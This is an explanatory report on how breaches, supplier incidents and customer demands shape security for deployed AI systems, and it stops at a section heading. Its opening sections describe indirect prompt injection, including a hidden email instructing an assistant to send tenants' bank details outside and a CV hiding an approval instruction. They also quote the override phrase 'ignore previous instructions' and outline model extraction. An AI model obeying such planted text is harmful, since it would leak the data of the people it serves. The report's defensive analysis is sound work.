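# How breaches and customer demand change security practice for deployed AI systems

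## Deployed AI systems and the pressures to secure them

A deployed AI system is an AI model in use by customers or staff, together with the software, data and accounts connected to it. Examples include a chatbot on a bank's website and an assistant that reads a company's email and drafts replies. The company that supplies the model, or a product built on one, is the vendor. An organisation that buys the product for its own work, or builds it into something it sells, is a business customer. Both have to keep outsiders from reading what passes through the system or steering what it does, and the model's owner also has to keep them from copying the model. Companies revise these protections when something goes wrong, a large customer asks, the public grows worried, or a law comes into force. It is much less clear how far any of these events changes what companies do, beyond leading them to issue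 a patch and a press release.

### One request, step by step

Take an invented letting agency. One morning a clerk types into the office assistant: read the emails that came in overnight and draft replies.

The request first reaches the application, the program with the text box and the login page. Anyone who has the clerk's password can log in as the clerk and read old conversations. Anyone who has an API key, the secret string one program uses to identify itself to another, can likewise pose as that program. This is the simplest form of data leakage, which is the exposure of prompts, chats, files, credentials or account data to people who should not have them.

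The application then builds the model's input by placing the clerk's sentence after the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt). It often adds documents it has fetched for the request, such as a tenancy agreement. The model receives all of this as a single run of text and repeatedly predicts the next fragment until the answer is complete. It makes these predictions using its weights, a very large collection of numbers adjusted during training.

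Model theft happens at this step, in one of two ways. An attacker can break into the machines that hold the weights and copy them, or can copy the model's abilities by sending it questions and training another model on the answers, which is called distillation. Developers routinely use distillation legitimately, but it counts as theft when it breaks the owner's terms. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, also describes a narrower attack called model extraction, in which an attacker uses carefully chosen queries to learn facts about how a model is built. Researchers have used it on commercial models to work out their internal width and, up to some mathematical ambiguity, the contents of one layer.

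To read the mail, the model writes a command, and the application runs it on the mail server and adds the emails to the model's input. Software that repeatedly acts on a model's output and feeds the results back to the model is called an agent. An email might contain white text on a white background telling the assistant to find the tenants' bank details and send them to an outside address. If the model follows that instruction, the agency has suffered a prompt injection, which is text placed in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is "indirect" because the attacker did not interact with the assistant and only wrote something it would later read. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction to approve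 the CV inside the CV.

The weakness comes from that single run of text. NIST traces many of the security flaws in language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. It likens this to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous, but his objection is compatible with NIST's account of the cause because it concerns the cure. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets the contents of a form as a command. No such guarantee is possible inside a language model, which doesn't distinguish commands from data and treats everything as text to continue. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed in the way SQL injection was.

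When the drafts are ready, the system usually keeps a record of the exchange. David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including all of the model's inputs and outputs, since an attacker will often need several attempts before one works. But a full log is also a second copy of the clerk's correspondence that someone could steal.

AI vendors rent computers, and often whole models, from other companies, so a supplier that customers have never heard of may hold their data. A leak can therefore start at the supplier, as it did this autumn when attackers broke into the model-hosting firm Fireworks AI and, according to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), obtained chats from users of Notion's workspace software.

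Data leakage, prompt injection and model theft can overlap, because prompt injection is a method while data leakage is a result. The white-on-white email involves both, so two careful people counting incidents by type could classify it differently.

### Ordinary controls and AI-specific ones

Much of what protects the letting agency is ordinary computer security. Access rights determine which employees can open the log of conversations, and patching closes known holes in the mail server. The agency would need both for any networked system that stored its records, with or without AI.

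An AI-specific control is a measure that exists because the system is an AI, such as a limit on what an agent may do after reading untrusted text. David C takes a rule of thumb for this from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The agency would not let a stranger who emails it send messages from the clerk's account, so an assistant that has just read a stranger's email should not be able to send them either. The rule assumes that the model will sometimes be fooled and limits the resulting harm, but it does not make the model harder to fool.

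Another example comes from the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which tells developers to protect the interfaces they offer to outsiders and suggests limiting how fast anyone can query a model, to slow reverse engineering. Websites have limited request rates for decades, so only the purpose makes this control specific to AI. A company could reasonably classify it as either an AI-specific control or a general security control, which is one reason to treat any single figure for the share of firms with AI-specific controls with some care.

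The two sorts of control also differ in how long they last. A patched mail server generally stays patched. According to the UK government's *AI Insights* guidance, updated in March 2026, models do not get overnight fixes as ordinary software does, and tests and safeguards built around one model rarely carry over in full to its next version or to another vendor's model. A filter that worked well may do much less after the model is upgraded, even if nobody has changed the filter. The code of practice therefore advises developers to treat a major update as a new model and test its security again.

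Ordinary security controls remain a priority. In LLMjacking, criminals steal the credentials for somebody's paid access to a model, then use that access or resell it. They don't need to trick the model, because a stolen key is enough, as with any other online service.

### Who bears the loss, and who can press for change

In a paper on the economics of security, excerpted in TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007), Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore argued that bad incentives cause security failures at least as often as bad design does. They said systems are most likely to fail when the person guarding them does not bear the full cost of a failure. It therefore matters who bears the cost of each kind of incident.

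A data leak first harms the people whose data it is. At the letting agency these are the tenants, who did not choose the assistant and may not know that it exists. The agency is affected next, since it has to change passwords and write letters. The vendor may lose business, depending on whether customers learn of the leak and can easily switch to another vendor.

Prompt injection spreads the loss in a similar way. NIST observes that the person harmed by an indirect injection is often the system's main user. With the doctored CV, the employer gets a worse shortlist and an honest applicant loses an interview, but the company that built the screening tool loses nothing directly.

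Model theft mainly hurts the model's owner. RAND, the American research institute, describes a model's weights as the product of large investments in data, algorithms and computing power, and a thief who copies them benefits from those investments without paying for them. Other people may also suffer if the thief uses the model to cause harm. But because the company that guards the weights also bears most of the loss, Anderson and Moore's reasoning suggests that vendors will need less outside pressure to protect their weights than to protect their customers' chats.

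In LLMjacking, the account holder is billed for the attacker's usage, and the vendor has made a sale unless it waives the charge. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) puts the cost to victims in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, quotes the same investigators on fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day and totals that reached $1 million at some organisations.

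Where the vendor does not feel the harm directly, something else has to make it act. There are four main candidates:

- An incident shows that a weakness is real and forces the company to spend time and money on it. It also tells other companies where to look.
- A business customer can refuse to sign until the vendor agrees to certain terms, for example zero data retention, under which the vendor does not store the customer's prompts and outputs after answering.
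- Public concern works through users who leave and through bad publicity. Its weak point, as Anderson and Moore saw it, is that most users cannot tell good security from bad, so developers earn little by improving it.
- Law imposes duties whether or not any customer asks for them, and can attach penalties.

The British code is an official document, but it is voluntary, so its "shall" marks a requirement only for those who choose to follow it. The provision on helping users contain the damage after an incident uses the weaker "should", so a company could meet every requirement in the code and still leave its customers without that help.

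### Containment, repair and standing change

Responses to these pressures differ in how much they change. Containment stops the current harm, and repair fixes the flaw the attacker used. A standing change permanently alters a default, design or rule so that it also covers cases nobody has encountered yet.

Suppose the assistant did send the tenants' bank details to the outside address. Within the hour, the vendor switches off the assistant's ability to send email and deletes the hostile message from the inbox. This contains the breach, but the product will be as vulnerable as before once someone switches sending back on. Over the following week, the vendor's engineers change the email reader to strip out invisible text before the model sees it. This repairs the flaw, but the next attacker can write the same instruction in visible text in the middle of a long, boring message. A standing change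 would be a rule for all of the vendor's products that an assistant that has read outside text cannot send anything until a person approves it. A test would block the release of any version that breaks the rule.

A deeper change in security practice is not necessarily a better one. Containment is sometimes enough, and a company can permanently adopt a useless rule. Repairs also vary in quality. For example, David C warns against filters that look for known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can reword the request in endless ways.

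The history of SQL injection gives some idea of how long a lasting change in security practice can take. David C dates the first descriptions of the attack to the 1990s and its peak to around 2010, when a great many websites used databases and few of their owners had dealt with the risk. A decade of break-ins and leaks then led to better defaults, and the attack is now rare on websites. But programmers could build a real cure for SQL injection into those defaults, and so far they have only had ways to make prompt injection attacks less likely or less harmful.

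### What a vendor's announcement is evidence of

Most of what outsiders know about a company's response comes from the company. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) is a typical example. It lists training that teaches models to tell trusted instructions from untrusted ones, automated monitors that block attacks, isolated environments for running code, rewards for researchers who report flaws, and thousands of hours of attacks by internal and external testers. OpenAI acknowledges that the problem remains unsolved, but it does not report how often attacks succeed with or without these defences.

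Such a post is good evidence that OpenAI says it has taken these steps, and outsiders can verify some of them. Anyone with an account could check whether the agent pauses before a purchase, or stops work on a sensitive site when the user switches to another tab. Outsiders cannot see the monitors, so they have to trust that these exist. Confirming that a feature exists also does not show how well it works. For example, an agent's requests for permission do not protect users who click "yes" without reading them.

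Testing a defence requires someone to attack it, preferably someone who does not work for the vendor and who adapts when the first attempts fail. NIST cautions that current tests may underestimate what an attacker with more time, more resources or better luck could do, and that the results apply to a model only at the time of testing, before new attacks appear or its capabilities change. Certification does not necessarily show that a product is secure either. Anderson and Moore reported that some schemes for evaluating security products were so badly run that the approved products were less secure than products picked at random.

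## What firms change after a breach

Economists have studied what breaches change without relying on company announcements. They have counted the security products firms installed and the jobs they advertised before and after an attack, and have tracked the firms' share prices. These studies cover ordinary cyberattacks, mostly on American companies between 1999 and 2022, and have no separate results for AI systems. They are still the best evidence available, because the stronger ones compare breached firms with similar firms that reported no breach.

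### How much a breach ought to change

A firm that suffers a breach will spend more on security only if it has a reason to. The standard account of such reasons is a model that Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published in 2002, and which Gordon, Loeb and Zhou's *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) explains for managers. A firm has some body of information to protect. Call the probability of a breach under present conditions v, the money the firm would lose L, and its extra spending on security z. Before any extra spending, the expected loss is vL. Spending lowers the probability of a breach from v to S(z, v), and each further dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The firm's expected net gain is therefore

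(v − S(z, v)) × L − z

and it peaks where one more dollar of security saves exactly one dollar of expected loss.

The best level of spending depends on the shape of S, which Gordon and Loeb left open. For two broad families of curves, they showed that the best level never exceeds vL/e, or about 37% of the firm's expected loss.

Suppose a firm's chance of a breach, v, is 0.2 and its loss from one, L, is $5 million. The expected loss is $1 million, and the ceiling on security spending is about $368,000. The best budget may be well below that. For example, if spending z dollars lowers the chance of a breach to S = v/(1 + z/100,000), a curve from one of the two families, then the first $100,000 halves the chance. The firm does best by spending about $216,000, which lowers the chance from 20% to about 6%.

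If customers bear half of the loss, the firm counts only its own $2.5 million, so its expected loss falls to $500,000 and the ceiling on its security spending halves to about $184,000. On the same curve, it spends about $124,000, which leaves the chance of a breach at about 9%. The firm rationally buys less security even though attackers are no weaker and security is no more expensive.

The White House's Council of Economic Advisers, in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), warned of this kind of rational underinvestment. In a 2024 Bank of Canada model, *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, clients cannot see what a firm spends on security, and firms also underinvest until a regulator sets a minimum or moves the cost of attacks from clients to firms.

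The 37% figure depends on the curve assumed to relate security spending to the chance of a breach, so managers should not treat it as a universal limit. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson (2006) tried the curve S = v(1 − z/b)^k, where the chance of a breach, S, falls to zero once spending, z, reaches b. The best level of spending can then be as high as ((k − 1)/k)^(k − 1) of the expected loss. That share is close to 37% when k is very large and approaches 50% as k falls towards 2. Willemson showed that a slightly altered version of the curve meets all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions, so their framework allows spending of nearly half the expected loss. Without the condition that the curve's second derivative be continuous, the figure can approach 100%. Mathematicians have since extended the 37% result to many other curves, but nobody knows which curve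 describes a given company. Willemson saw no reason to assume that either of the original families of curves matches any real threat.

In this model, a breach matters only for what the firm learns from it. The firm may learn that v or L is higher than it had believed, or that its past spending achieved less than it had hoped. A firm whose estimates were already right would fix the hole and change nothing else, even though this would look complacent to outsiders. A higher v does not always justify a bigger budget. *Investing in Cybersecurity* points out that it can be worth spending more on moderately vulnerable information than on highly vulnerable information if the money does more good there.

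The model fits prompt injection badly because Gordon and Loeb assumed that enough spending can bring the probability of a breach as close to zero as the firm likes, and prompt injection may never have a complete fix. If half of the risk remains whatever the firm spends, spending can reduce only the other half, and on the same curves the ceiling on spending halves again. The firm then has more reason to reduce L, the loss from a breach, for example by restricting what an assistant can do after it reads a stranger's email. The basic model doesn't account for such measures because it treats L as fixed.

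### What ransomware victims installed

The most direct evidence on changes in security comes from victims of ransomware, an attack in which criminals typically lock an organisation's files and demand payment. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) matched each of 102 US organisations that had publicly disclosed such an attack in 2019 or 2020 with a firm that had no recorded attack. The matched firms were in the same narrow industry and had a similar number of employees. A commercial database listed the security products each organisation had installed in 2018 and 2022.

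The database sorts 507 security products into twelve categories. The team treated four as core: firewalls, identity and access management (which controls who can log in to what), endpoint security (which guards laptops and other devices), and systems that collect security logs and raise alerts. They also counted how many of five functions from NIST's cybersecurity framework each firm covered: identifying, protecting, detecting, responding and recovering.

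The two groups looked almost the same in 2018. To estimate the effect of an attack, the team used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among matched firms from the change among attacked firms. This removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general rise in security spending. Attacked firms went from an average of 1.31 core categories to 1.91, a gain of 0.60, while matched firms went from 1.41 to 1.37, a loss of 0.04. The difference is 0.60 − (−0.04) = 0.64, as if roughly two in three attacked firms had added one core category because of the attack.

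| Average per firm | Attacked firms, 2018 to 2022 | Matched firms, 2018 to 2022 | Estimated effect of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core categories (of 4) | 1.31 to 1.91 | 1.41 to 1.37 | 0.637 |
| NIST functions (of 5) | 1.54 to 2.42 | 1.51 to 1.93 | 0.471 |
| All categories (of 12) | 1.87 to 4.31 | 2.01 to 3.59 | 0.863 |
| Total products | 2.43 to 6.51 | 2.46 to 5.11 | 1.510 (not significant) |

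The estimates for categories and functions are statistically significant. The estimate for total products is the largest of the four, but it is so imprecise that the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to more than three products. The averages imply 1.43, which is a small mismatch within the paper. Hajizada and colleagues consider this outcome the least important of the four because it counts three firewalls at one firm as three products. That is reasonable, but an imprecise estimate doesn't show that attacks had no effect on the total.

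These changes are modest. Two or three years after an attack, the average victim still had products in fewer than two of the four core categories. Of the studies here, this one comes closest to measuring lasting change, because a product still in place in 2022 is unlikely to be just an emergency purchase from the week of the attack.

An installed product is firmer evidence than a survey answer, such as the 61% of breached businesses that reported preventive action in a UK government survey, but it doesn't prove use, since a company can buy an alert system and assign nobody to read the alerts. The sample also includes only disclosed attacks. Firms that disclosed attacks may have felt more pressure to improve than other victims, which would exaggerate the effect. Some of the matched firms may also have had attacks they didn't disclose, which would shrink it. One year of data from before the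 attacks is too little to check whether the two groups were already diverging.

The database's owner also changed its product classification between 2018 and 2022. This doesn't bias the comparison if it affected both groups equally, as the team argues. But the new classification may partly explain why the matched firms, oddly, gained about 1.6 categories overall while declining slightly in the four core ones.

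The team also concluded that attacked firms moved towards large vendors and towards "platform" vendors, which sell products in more than one category. The platform result looks overstated, because attacked firms mostly caught up from a lower start. Their average rose from 0.76 platform products to 7.31, while the average for matched firms rose from 1.04 to 7.25. The team's statistical method also gives a firm's first platform product almost seven times the weight of its second.

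Firms that install more security products after an attack are also acting late. Hajizada and colleagues cite Gandal and others, who found that security products adopted before an incident significantly reduce the likelihood of a breach, and Kwon and Johnson, who found that proactive security spending led to fewer later breaches.

### Whom breached firms try to hire

In *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches*, Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2022) used job advertisements to study whether firms address the cause of a breach or its symptoms. They counted security jobs as "substantive" hiring, and legal and public-relations jobs as "symbolic". They compared the six months before each breach became public with the six months after, using data on 1,435 US organisations that had a breach and 87,628 that did not.

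After a breach, firms were 2.1 percentage points more likely to advertise at least one security job in a given month, and also 2.1 points more likely to advertise a legal or public-relations job. Breached firms advertised security jobs in about a quarter of months anyway, so the relative increase in security advertising was roughly one-twelfth. The effect on security jobs grew from 1.3 points in the quarter that began with the announcement to 3.4 points in the next quarter.

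Two checks suggest that the breaches caused the hiring. Breached firms did not advertise more unrelated jobs, and firms that had lost paper files or portable devices did not look for more security staff. The effect on security jobs was larger, at 3.6 points, when outsiders had hacked the firm or committed card fraud.

In the 2025 journal version, the team kept the estimate of about two points for security jobs. They estimated the average firm's extra demand for security, legal and public-relations workers combined at $61,961 a year in wages, which they described as small for these firms. They also found that firms often recruited public-relations staff before security staff.

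Calling the recruitment of lawyers "symbolic" is a little harsh, since a breach creates legal work, including the notices that American states require. Job advertisements also don't show whether anyone was hired, and a firm that brings in outside consultants may not advertise at all. The six-month window is a bigger limitation for judging lasting change, because it is too short to show whether the new posts survived the next budget.

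When a breach drew heavy media attention, the probability that the firm would advertise a security job rose by 6.6 percentage points, with no significant change for legal and public-relations jobs. When a breach drew little attention, the probability rose slightly for both groups of jobs. Measuring attention by Google searches instead of news coverage gave a similar pattern. Bana and colleagues conclude that public scrutiny pushes firms to address the cause of the breach.

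Another explanation is that journalists cover the worst breaches, which need more security staff regardless of coverage. The team partly addressed this by showing that, after they excluded 21 breaches of more than a million records, media attention had almost no correlation with the number of records exposed. But the number of records is a crude measure of severity, since a thousand medical files may matter more than a million email addresses. The publicity result also comes from the 2022 working paper and doesn't appear in the abstract of the journal version, so I would be cautious about relying on it.

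Even if publicity works, most breaches get little of it. The Strategic Management Society's *When does corporate misconduct become scandal* reports that only 36% of 224 breaches at listed US companies between 2015 and 2018 received media attention. Companies also have some control over this. Foerderer and Schuetz, as described by Bana and colleagues, found that listed companies time their announcements for busy news days. On those days, the median company lost about $85 million in market value, compared with $347 million on other days.

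### Do investors punish a breach?

*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) describes the usual theory behind disclosure laws, which is that firms will protect data better because they fear losing customers. If breaches were very costly to firms, share prices should fall when investors hear the news. Researchers test this with event studies, which estimate how a share would have performed without the news and subtract that from how it actually performed.

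Acquisti, Friedman and Telang (2006), in *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?*, found a statistically significant fall in share prices on the day a breach was announced, but the effect soon became insignificant. Richardson, Smith and Watson (2019), in *Much Ado about Nothing*, put the average fall at less than 0.3%, apart from a few catastrophic breaches. *Do security breaches matter?*, which covers 2005 to 2017, found that prices typically dipped just before the media announcement and rose just after it, often by more than they had fallen.

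Other researchers found larger effects. Tosun (2021), in *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity*, narrowed 267 attacks on listed US companies to 58 confirmed first-time incidents and found an average return of about −0.9% on the day. Akey, Lewellen and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking Corporate Reputations*, studied 287 breaches from 1999 to 2015 and found a fall of 1.5% over the 30 days after a breach. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* corrects for the extra volatility around such events and for the tendency of shares to move together. It found no significant effect from cyber incidents as a whole between 2012 and 2022, but an average loss of 1.3%, or $1.9 billion, from data breaches.

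The studies probably disagree partly because they chose different incidents and counted different numbers of days. They also differ on longer-term effects. Tosun found no significant change in company performance over the following five years, while Akey and colleagues found that breached companies' market value stayed lower, relative to the book value of their assets, for several years. A few disastrous breaches do bring a market penalty, but the penalty for a typical breach is somewhere between zero and 1.5%.

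A 0.3% fall in the share price of a company worth $10 billion is a loss of $30 million in market value, an amount that would buy a good deal of security. But share prices often move that much on an ordinary day, so a board looking at the chart could easily miss the drop.

Weak penalties may help explain low security spending. *Data breaches harm companies, but not in the way you might think*, California State University, Long Beach's summary of the Richardson study, quotes Jason Spaltro, then Sony's head of information security: "I will not invest $10 million to avoid a possible $1 million loss." By Gordon and Loeb's reasoning he was right, because a firm should never spend more on security than the loss it expects. But his calculation includes only Sony's loss. *Breached and Denied* (Pang and Vance, 2025) studies refused mortgage applications, a harm to people whose data leaks that does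 not appear in the breached company's accounts.

Yet companies respond to breaches even when investors barely react. Akey and colleagues found that, in the four years after a breach, firms were 9.2 to 12.6 percentage points more likely to discuss IT security in their annual reports, compared with a usual rate of 13.9%. They treat this as a sign of investment, though discussing security costs much less than improving it.

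The same firms gave $700,000 to $1.49 million more to charity each year and increased their political donations. They raised wages only when the breach had exposed employees' records. The published version of the study (Akey, Lewellen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same general pattern. As with the job advertisements, part of the response goes into repairing relationships and does not improve the systems that failed.

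Share prices are therefore a poor explanation for the changes that ransomware victims made. A simpler explanation is that ransomware can stop the victim's business, so the victim itself bears much of the loss. Gordon and Loeb's model predicts more spending in that case. Hajizada and colleagues cite research showing that firms increase their security investment more when a breach is expensive or when an outsider discovers it.

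### What carries over to AI systems

The findings apply most directly to attacks on AI systems that use ordinary methods. LLMjacking begins with stolen credentials, and a break-in at a supplier may require nothing more sophisticated. Identity management and alert systems, two of the core categories that ransomware victims added, help against both. Account holders also have a good incentive to act against LLMjacking because they receive the bill.

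Prompt injection is different because a vendor cannot fix it just by buying a type of security product it lacks. The vendor may have to redesign what its assistant can do, which a count of installed products would not measure. That count could even rise while the assistant stayed just as easy to fool. But a vendor that changes a default can protect all of its customers at once, whereas each ransomware victim was protecting only itself.

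Investors and customers may also react differently to a breach at an AI vendor. Akey and colleagues chose to study data breaches partly because a breach usually reveals little about a company's products. Their example is a leak of employee records at Coca-Cola, which didn't affect the taste of the drink. An AI vendor's product handles customers' text, so a leak is evidence about the product itself and gives business customers more reason to leave than Coca-Cola drinkers had. But if competing models share the same weakness, as they do with prompt injection, customers gain little by switching, and the vendor is less likely to lose them.

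Lasting change is also harder to measure for AI filters. A firewall that was still installed in 2022 is a reasonable sign of it, but an AI filter still in place two years later may no longer work, because a model upgrade can weaken it.

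## How vendors respond to data leaks

Data usually leaks from an AI service in one of four ways: a bug shows one user another user's records, somebody leaves a database open to the internet, a thief logs in with a stolen password or key, or a thief breaks into a supplier and takes data the vendor had sent it. A vendor can fix a bug or an open database in its own systems, but stolen keys and breached suppliers are harder to deal with because the vendor may have to change what it gives to other companies.

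### A bug and an open database

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations in their own chat history, and OpenAI took the service offline. Four days later, it said the fault was in redis-py, an open-source library its servers used to fetch user data from a cache, a fast temporary store. The servers sent requests and received replies in order over shared connections. If a server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply stayed in the queue and could go to the next user whose request used that connection. A server change OpenAI made on the morning of 20 March caused a surge in cancellations. The bug may also have revealed payment details, including the last four digits of a card number, for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active in a nine-hour window.

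Taking ChatGPT offline contained the leak, and a patch to the library fixed the flaw. OpenAI also added a permanent check that cached data belonged to the user requesting it, which would also catch mix-ups caused by undiscovered bugs. An online shop could have had the same bug and used the same check, since neither was specific to AI.

A leak from exposed storage is relatively simple to fix. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a database belonging to DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including chats and secret keys. DeepSeek closed the database soon after Wiz reported it. This contained the leak and fixed the mistake, but it would not stop an engineer from leaving another database open later.

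### Mixpanel and the promise of stricter requirements

OpenAI used Mixpanel, a web analytics company, to study how people used the site where developers manage their access to its models. In November 2025 an attacker exported a dataset from Mixpanel's systems. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the dataset may have included names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser and operating-system details, referring websites and account IDs. The attacker did not get any chats, passwords, API keys or payment details.

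Mixpanel discovered the intrusion on 9 November and gave OpenAI the affected dataset 16 days later, on 25 November. OpenAI published its notice the next day. Mixpanel had told OpenAI earlier that it was investigating, but OpenAI has not said when. Until OpenAI had the data, it could hardly tell which users to warn, and those users were exposed to phishing emails that could use their names and real account IDs. In December OpenAI corrected its description of who was affected to include a limited number of ChatGPT users who had submitted help requests or logged in to the developer site. It said it had notified them at the same time as everyone else.

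OpenAI removed Mixpanel from its services and then stopped using the company. It also said that it was expanding its security reviews of suppliers and raising its requirements for all of them. Outsiders can check the removal, because web analytics code usually runs in the visitor's browser, where anyone with some technical skill can look for it. The new requirements are much harder to check, because OpenAI did not describe them, give a date for them or explain what would happen to a supplier that failed to meet them. Its December correction added nothing on the subject, and OpenAI's account contains no evidence that it has raised the requirements.

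The promised security requirements for suppliers could reduce risk much more than removing one supplier. If a vendor has 20 suppliers, each with an independent 2% chance of a breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. Dropping one supplier lowers it to 32%, and hiring a similar replacement returns it to 33%. Requirements that halved the risk at all 20 suppliers would lower it to 18%.

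A vendor can also limit the damage from a leak by sending its suppliers less data. An analytics company, for example, can count clicks without knowing anyone's name or email address. OpenAI announced no such change.

### Two breaches at Fireworks

Fireworks AI, a Californian company founded in 2022, runs AI models on its own computers for more than 10,000 customers. It specialises in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In October 2026 it had two breaches.

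On 6 October Fireworks discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. The intruder had accessed the environment variables in some customers' evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs. Environment variables are settings that a program reads from the computer it runs on, and programmers often use them to store API keys. The keys belonged to the customers and could give access to systems outside Fireworks.

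The second breach began with a security incident on 23 October at a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day, an intruder used the incident to reach Fireworks' development machines and run an unauthorised program, which exposed more customer data. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story, cites a person familiar with the matter who said the intruder took tens of thousands of files, some of them containing customer data.

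*Fireworks AI Breach*, by the security engineer Marc David (2026), recounts how the known damage from a breach at Fireworks grew between the company's bulletin of 9 October and its update of 9 November. Fireworks at first reported no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic (the prompts and answers that pass through a running model). By November, investigators from the security company Palo Alto Networks had found that the intruder had also reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, datasets and unfinished model weights.

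The first bulletin may have been accurate in reporting "no evidence" of access, since three days into an investigation, the investigators may not have looked everywhere yet. A customer who read it as "no access" would have learned otherwise only a month later.

Fireworks blames a criminal group engaged in LLMjacking. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) notes that this attribution is Fireworks' own and that the outlet could not check it. According to Claims Journal, Fireworks linked the group to the early October breach but did not say who was responsible for the later one. Fireworks has also not explained how the intruder first obtained the company's internal credentials, so outsiders cannot judge whether it has closed the original way in.

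### What Uber, Cursor and Notion had handed over

Uber had built a cloud storage environment for its supplier's work, according to CyberSec24's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver’s License Records* (2026). The storage held images of driver's licences and details extracted from them, including names, home addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers. The intruder got in with credentials stolen from Fireworks. Those credentials did not work on Uber's other systems, which limited the loss.

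Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had given Fireworks a key to a read-only cloud storage bucket. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, dated 13 November, describes the contents as a limited set of coding-agent traces, mostly from 2025. A trace is a record of an agent's work, and can include the files it read and the commands it ran. The traces came from users who had not switched on Cursor's Privacy Mode, which meant that Cursor was allowed to train models on their sessions. Cursor also ran models on Fireworks, as Simon Willison (2025) had publicly noted in May 2025 after reading Cursor's list of suppliers.

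Notion used Fireworks to run open-weight models inside its product. It also sent chat transcripts to Fireworks to be sorted into categories for Insights, a feature that helps customers understand how they use AI. Notion (2026) found Insights transcripts in the stolen data and reported that less than 1% of workspaces were affected. For most of those workspaces, the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them or where they came from. The lack of labels gives some protection, but someone could still identify an author who typed in a name or pasted a signed email.

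In each of these thefts, the intruder took copies of prompts and answers that customers had stored for other purposes, such as training models or producing usage statistics. This did not require intercepting live conversations with a model. Fireworks found no sign of access to inference traffic, and its inference service does not keep prompts and answers by default. A contract term that stopped Fireworks from keeping live prompts would not have protected the stored copies.

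The Cursor theft had the longest chain of consequences. A few of the traces contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove. Starting with these, the attacker got into online tools that Cursor's staff used and took archived source code, some customer support data and more credentials, including some that users had sent to the support team. The attacker then used one stolen credential to place a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's extension marketplace. Up to 5,000 users may have received it.

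The extension tried to install a back door on the user's computer for remote access. Cursor's *Security notice* of 29 October explains that mistakes in the malicious code made the crucial step fail on most machines. The extension still added the attacker's login key and sent out details of the computer, and removing it did not necessarily remove everything it had installed. Many of the people at risk had no reason to know of Fireworks.

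### When each company knew

The table combines the dates that the four companies have made public. All of them are in 2026.

| Date | Fireworks | Uber | Cursor | Notion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrusted to Fireworks | | Licence images and details, in storage that Uber built | Key to a bucket of coding-agent traces; model hosting | Chat transcripts and test data; model hosting |
| 6 October | Finds misuse of internal credentials | | | |
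| 7 October | | Intruder reads licence data | | |
| 9 October | First bulletin | Learns of the breach and cuts data connections | | |
| 24 October | Second breach, detected the same day | | | |
| 29 October | | | Malicious extension online for about 11 hours; first public notice | |
| 1 November | | | Blocks the last attacker activity it has seen | |
| 2 November | | | | Learns that someone accessed its test data |
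| 3–4 November | | | | Disconnects from Fireworks, then deletes its data there |
| 6 November | | | | Learns that customer data may be involved |
| 8–9 November | Confirms Notion's affected dataset; second bulletin | | | Contacts affected customers |
| 10 November | | Files notices with US states | | |
| 13 November | | | Publishes a full account | |

Uber's case is the most uncomfortable for Fireworks, because the intruder read the licence data on 7 October, a day after Fireworks discovered that its credentials were being misused and two days before it told Uber. If Fireworks had warned every customer on 6 October, Uber might have cut the connection in time. But Fireworks may not have known yet that Uber was affected, and a general warning would have alarmed thousands of customers who had lost nothing.

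Notion first heard from Fireworks on 2 November, 27 days after the discovery of the first breach and nine days after the second. Notion initially concluded that the intruder had taken only synthetic test data, but it still disconnected from Fireworks by the next morning and, on 4 November, deleted everything it had stored there. On 6 November, it learned that the intruder might also have taken customers' chats.

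Cursor's own monitoring detected the unauthorised activity, and the company then switched off the key. It has not given a date for either event, so nobody outside the company can tell how long the attacker was active before Cursor noticed. Cursor also has not said when Fireworks told it about the breach.

All three customers trace their incidents to Fireworks, but, as Marc David points out, no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused them all. The access to Uber's data fits the first breach, which Fireworks had discovered a day earlier. Notion's transcripts could have been taken in either breach, and Cursor has not said when its traces were copied. There may also have been more than one attacker. Greig reports that Google found some LLMjacking groups specialise in breaking in and then pass the access to others, who resell it. A customer's stolen key could be passed on in the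 same way.

### How many drivers

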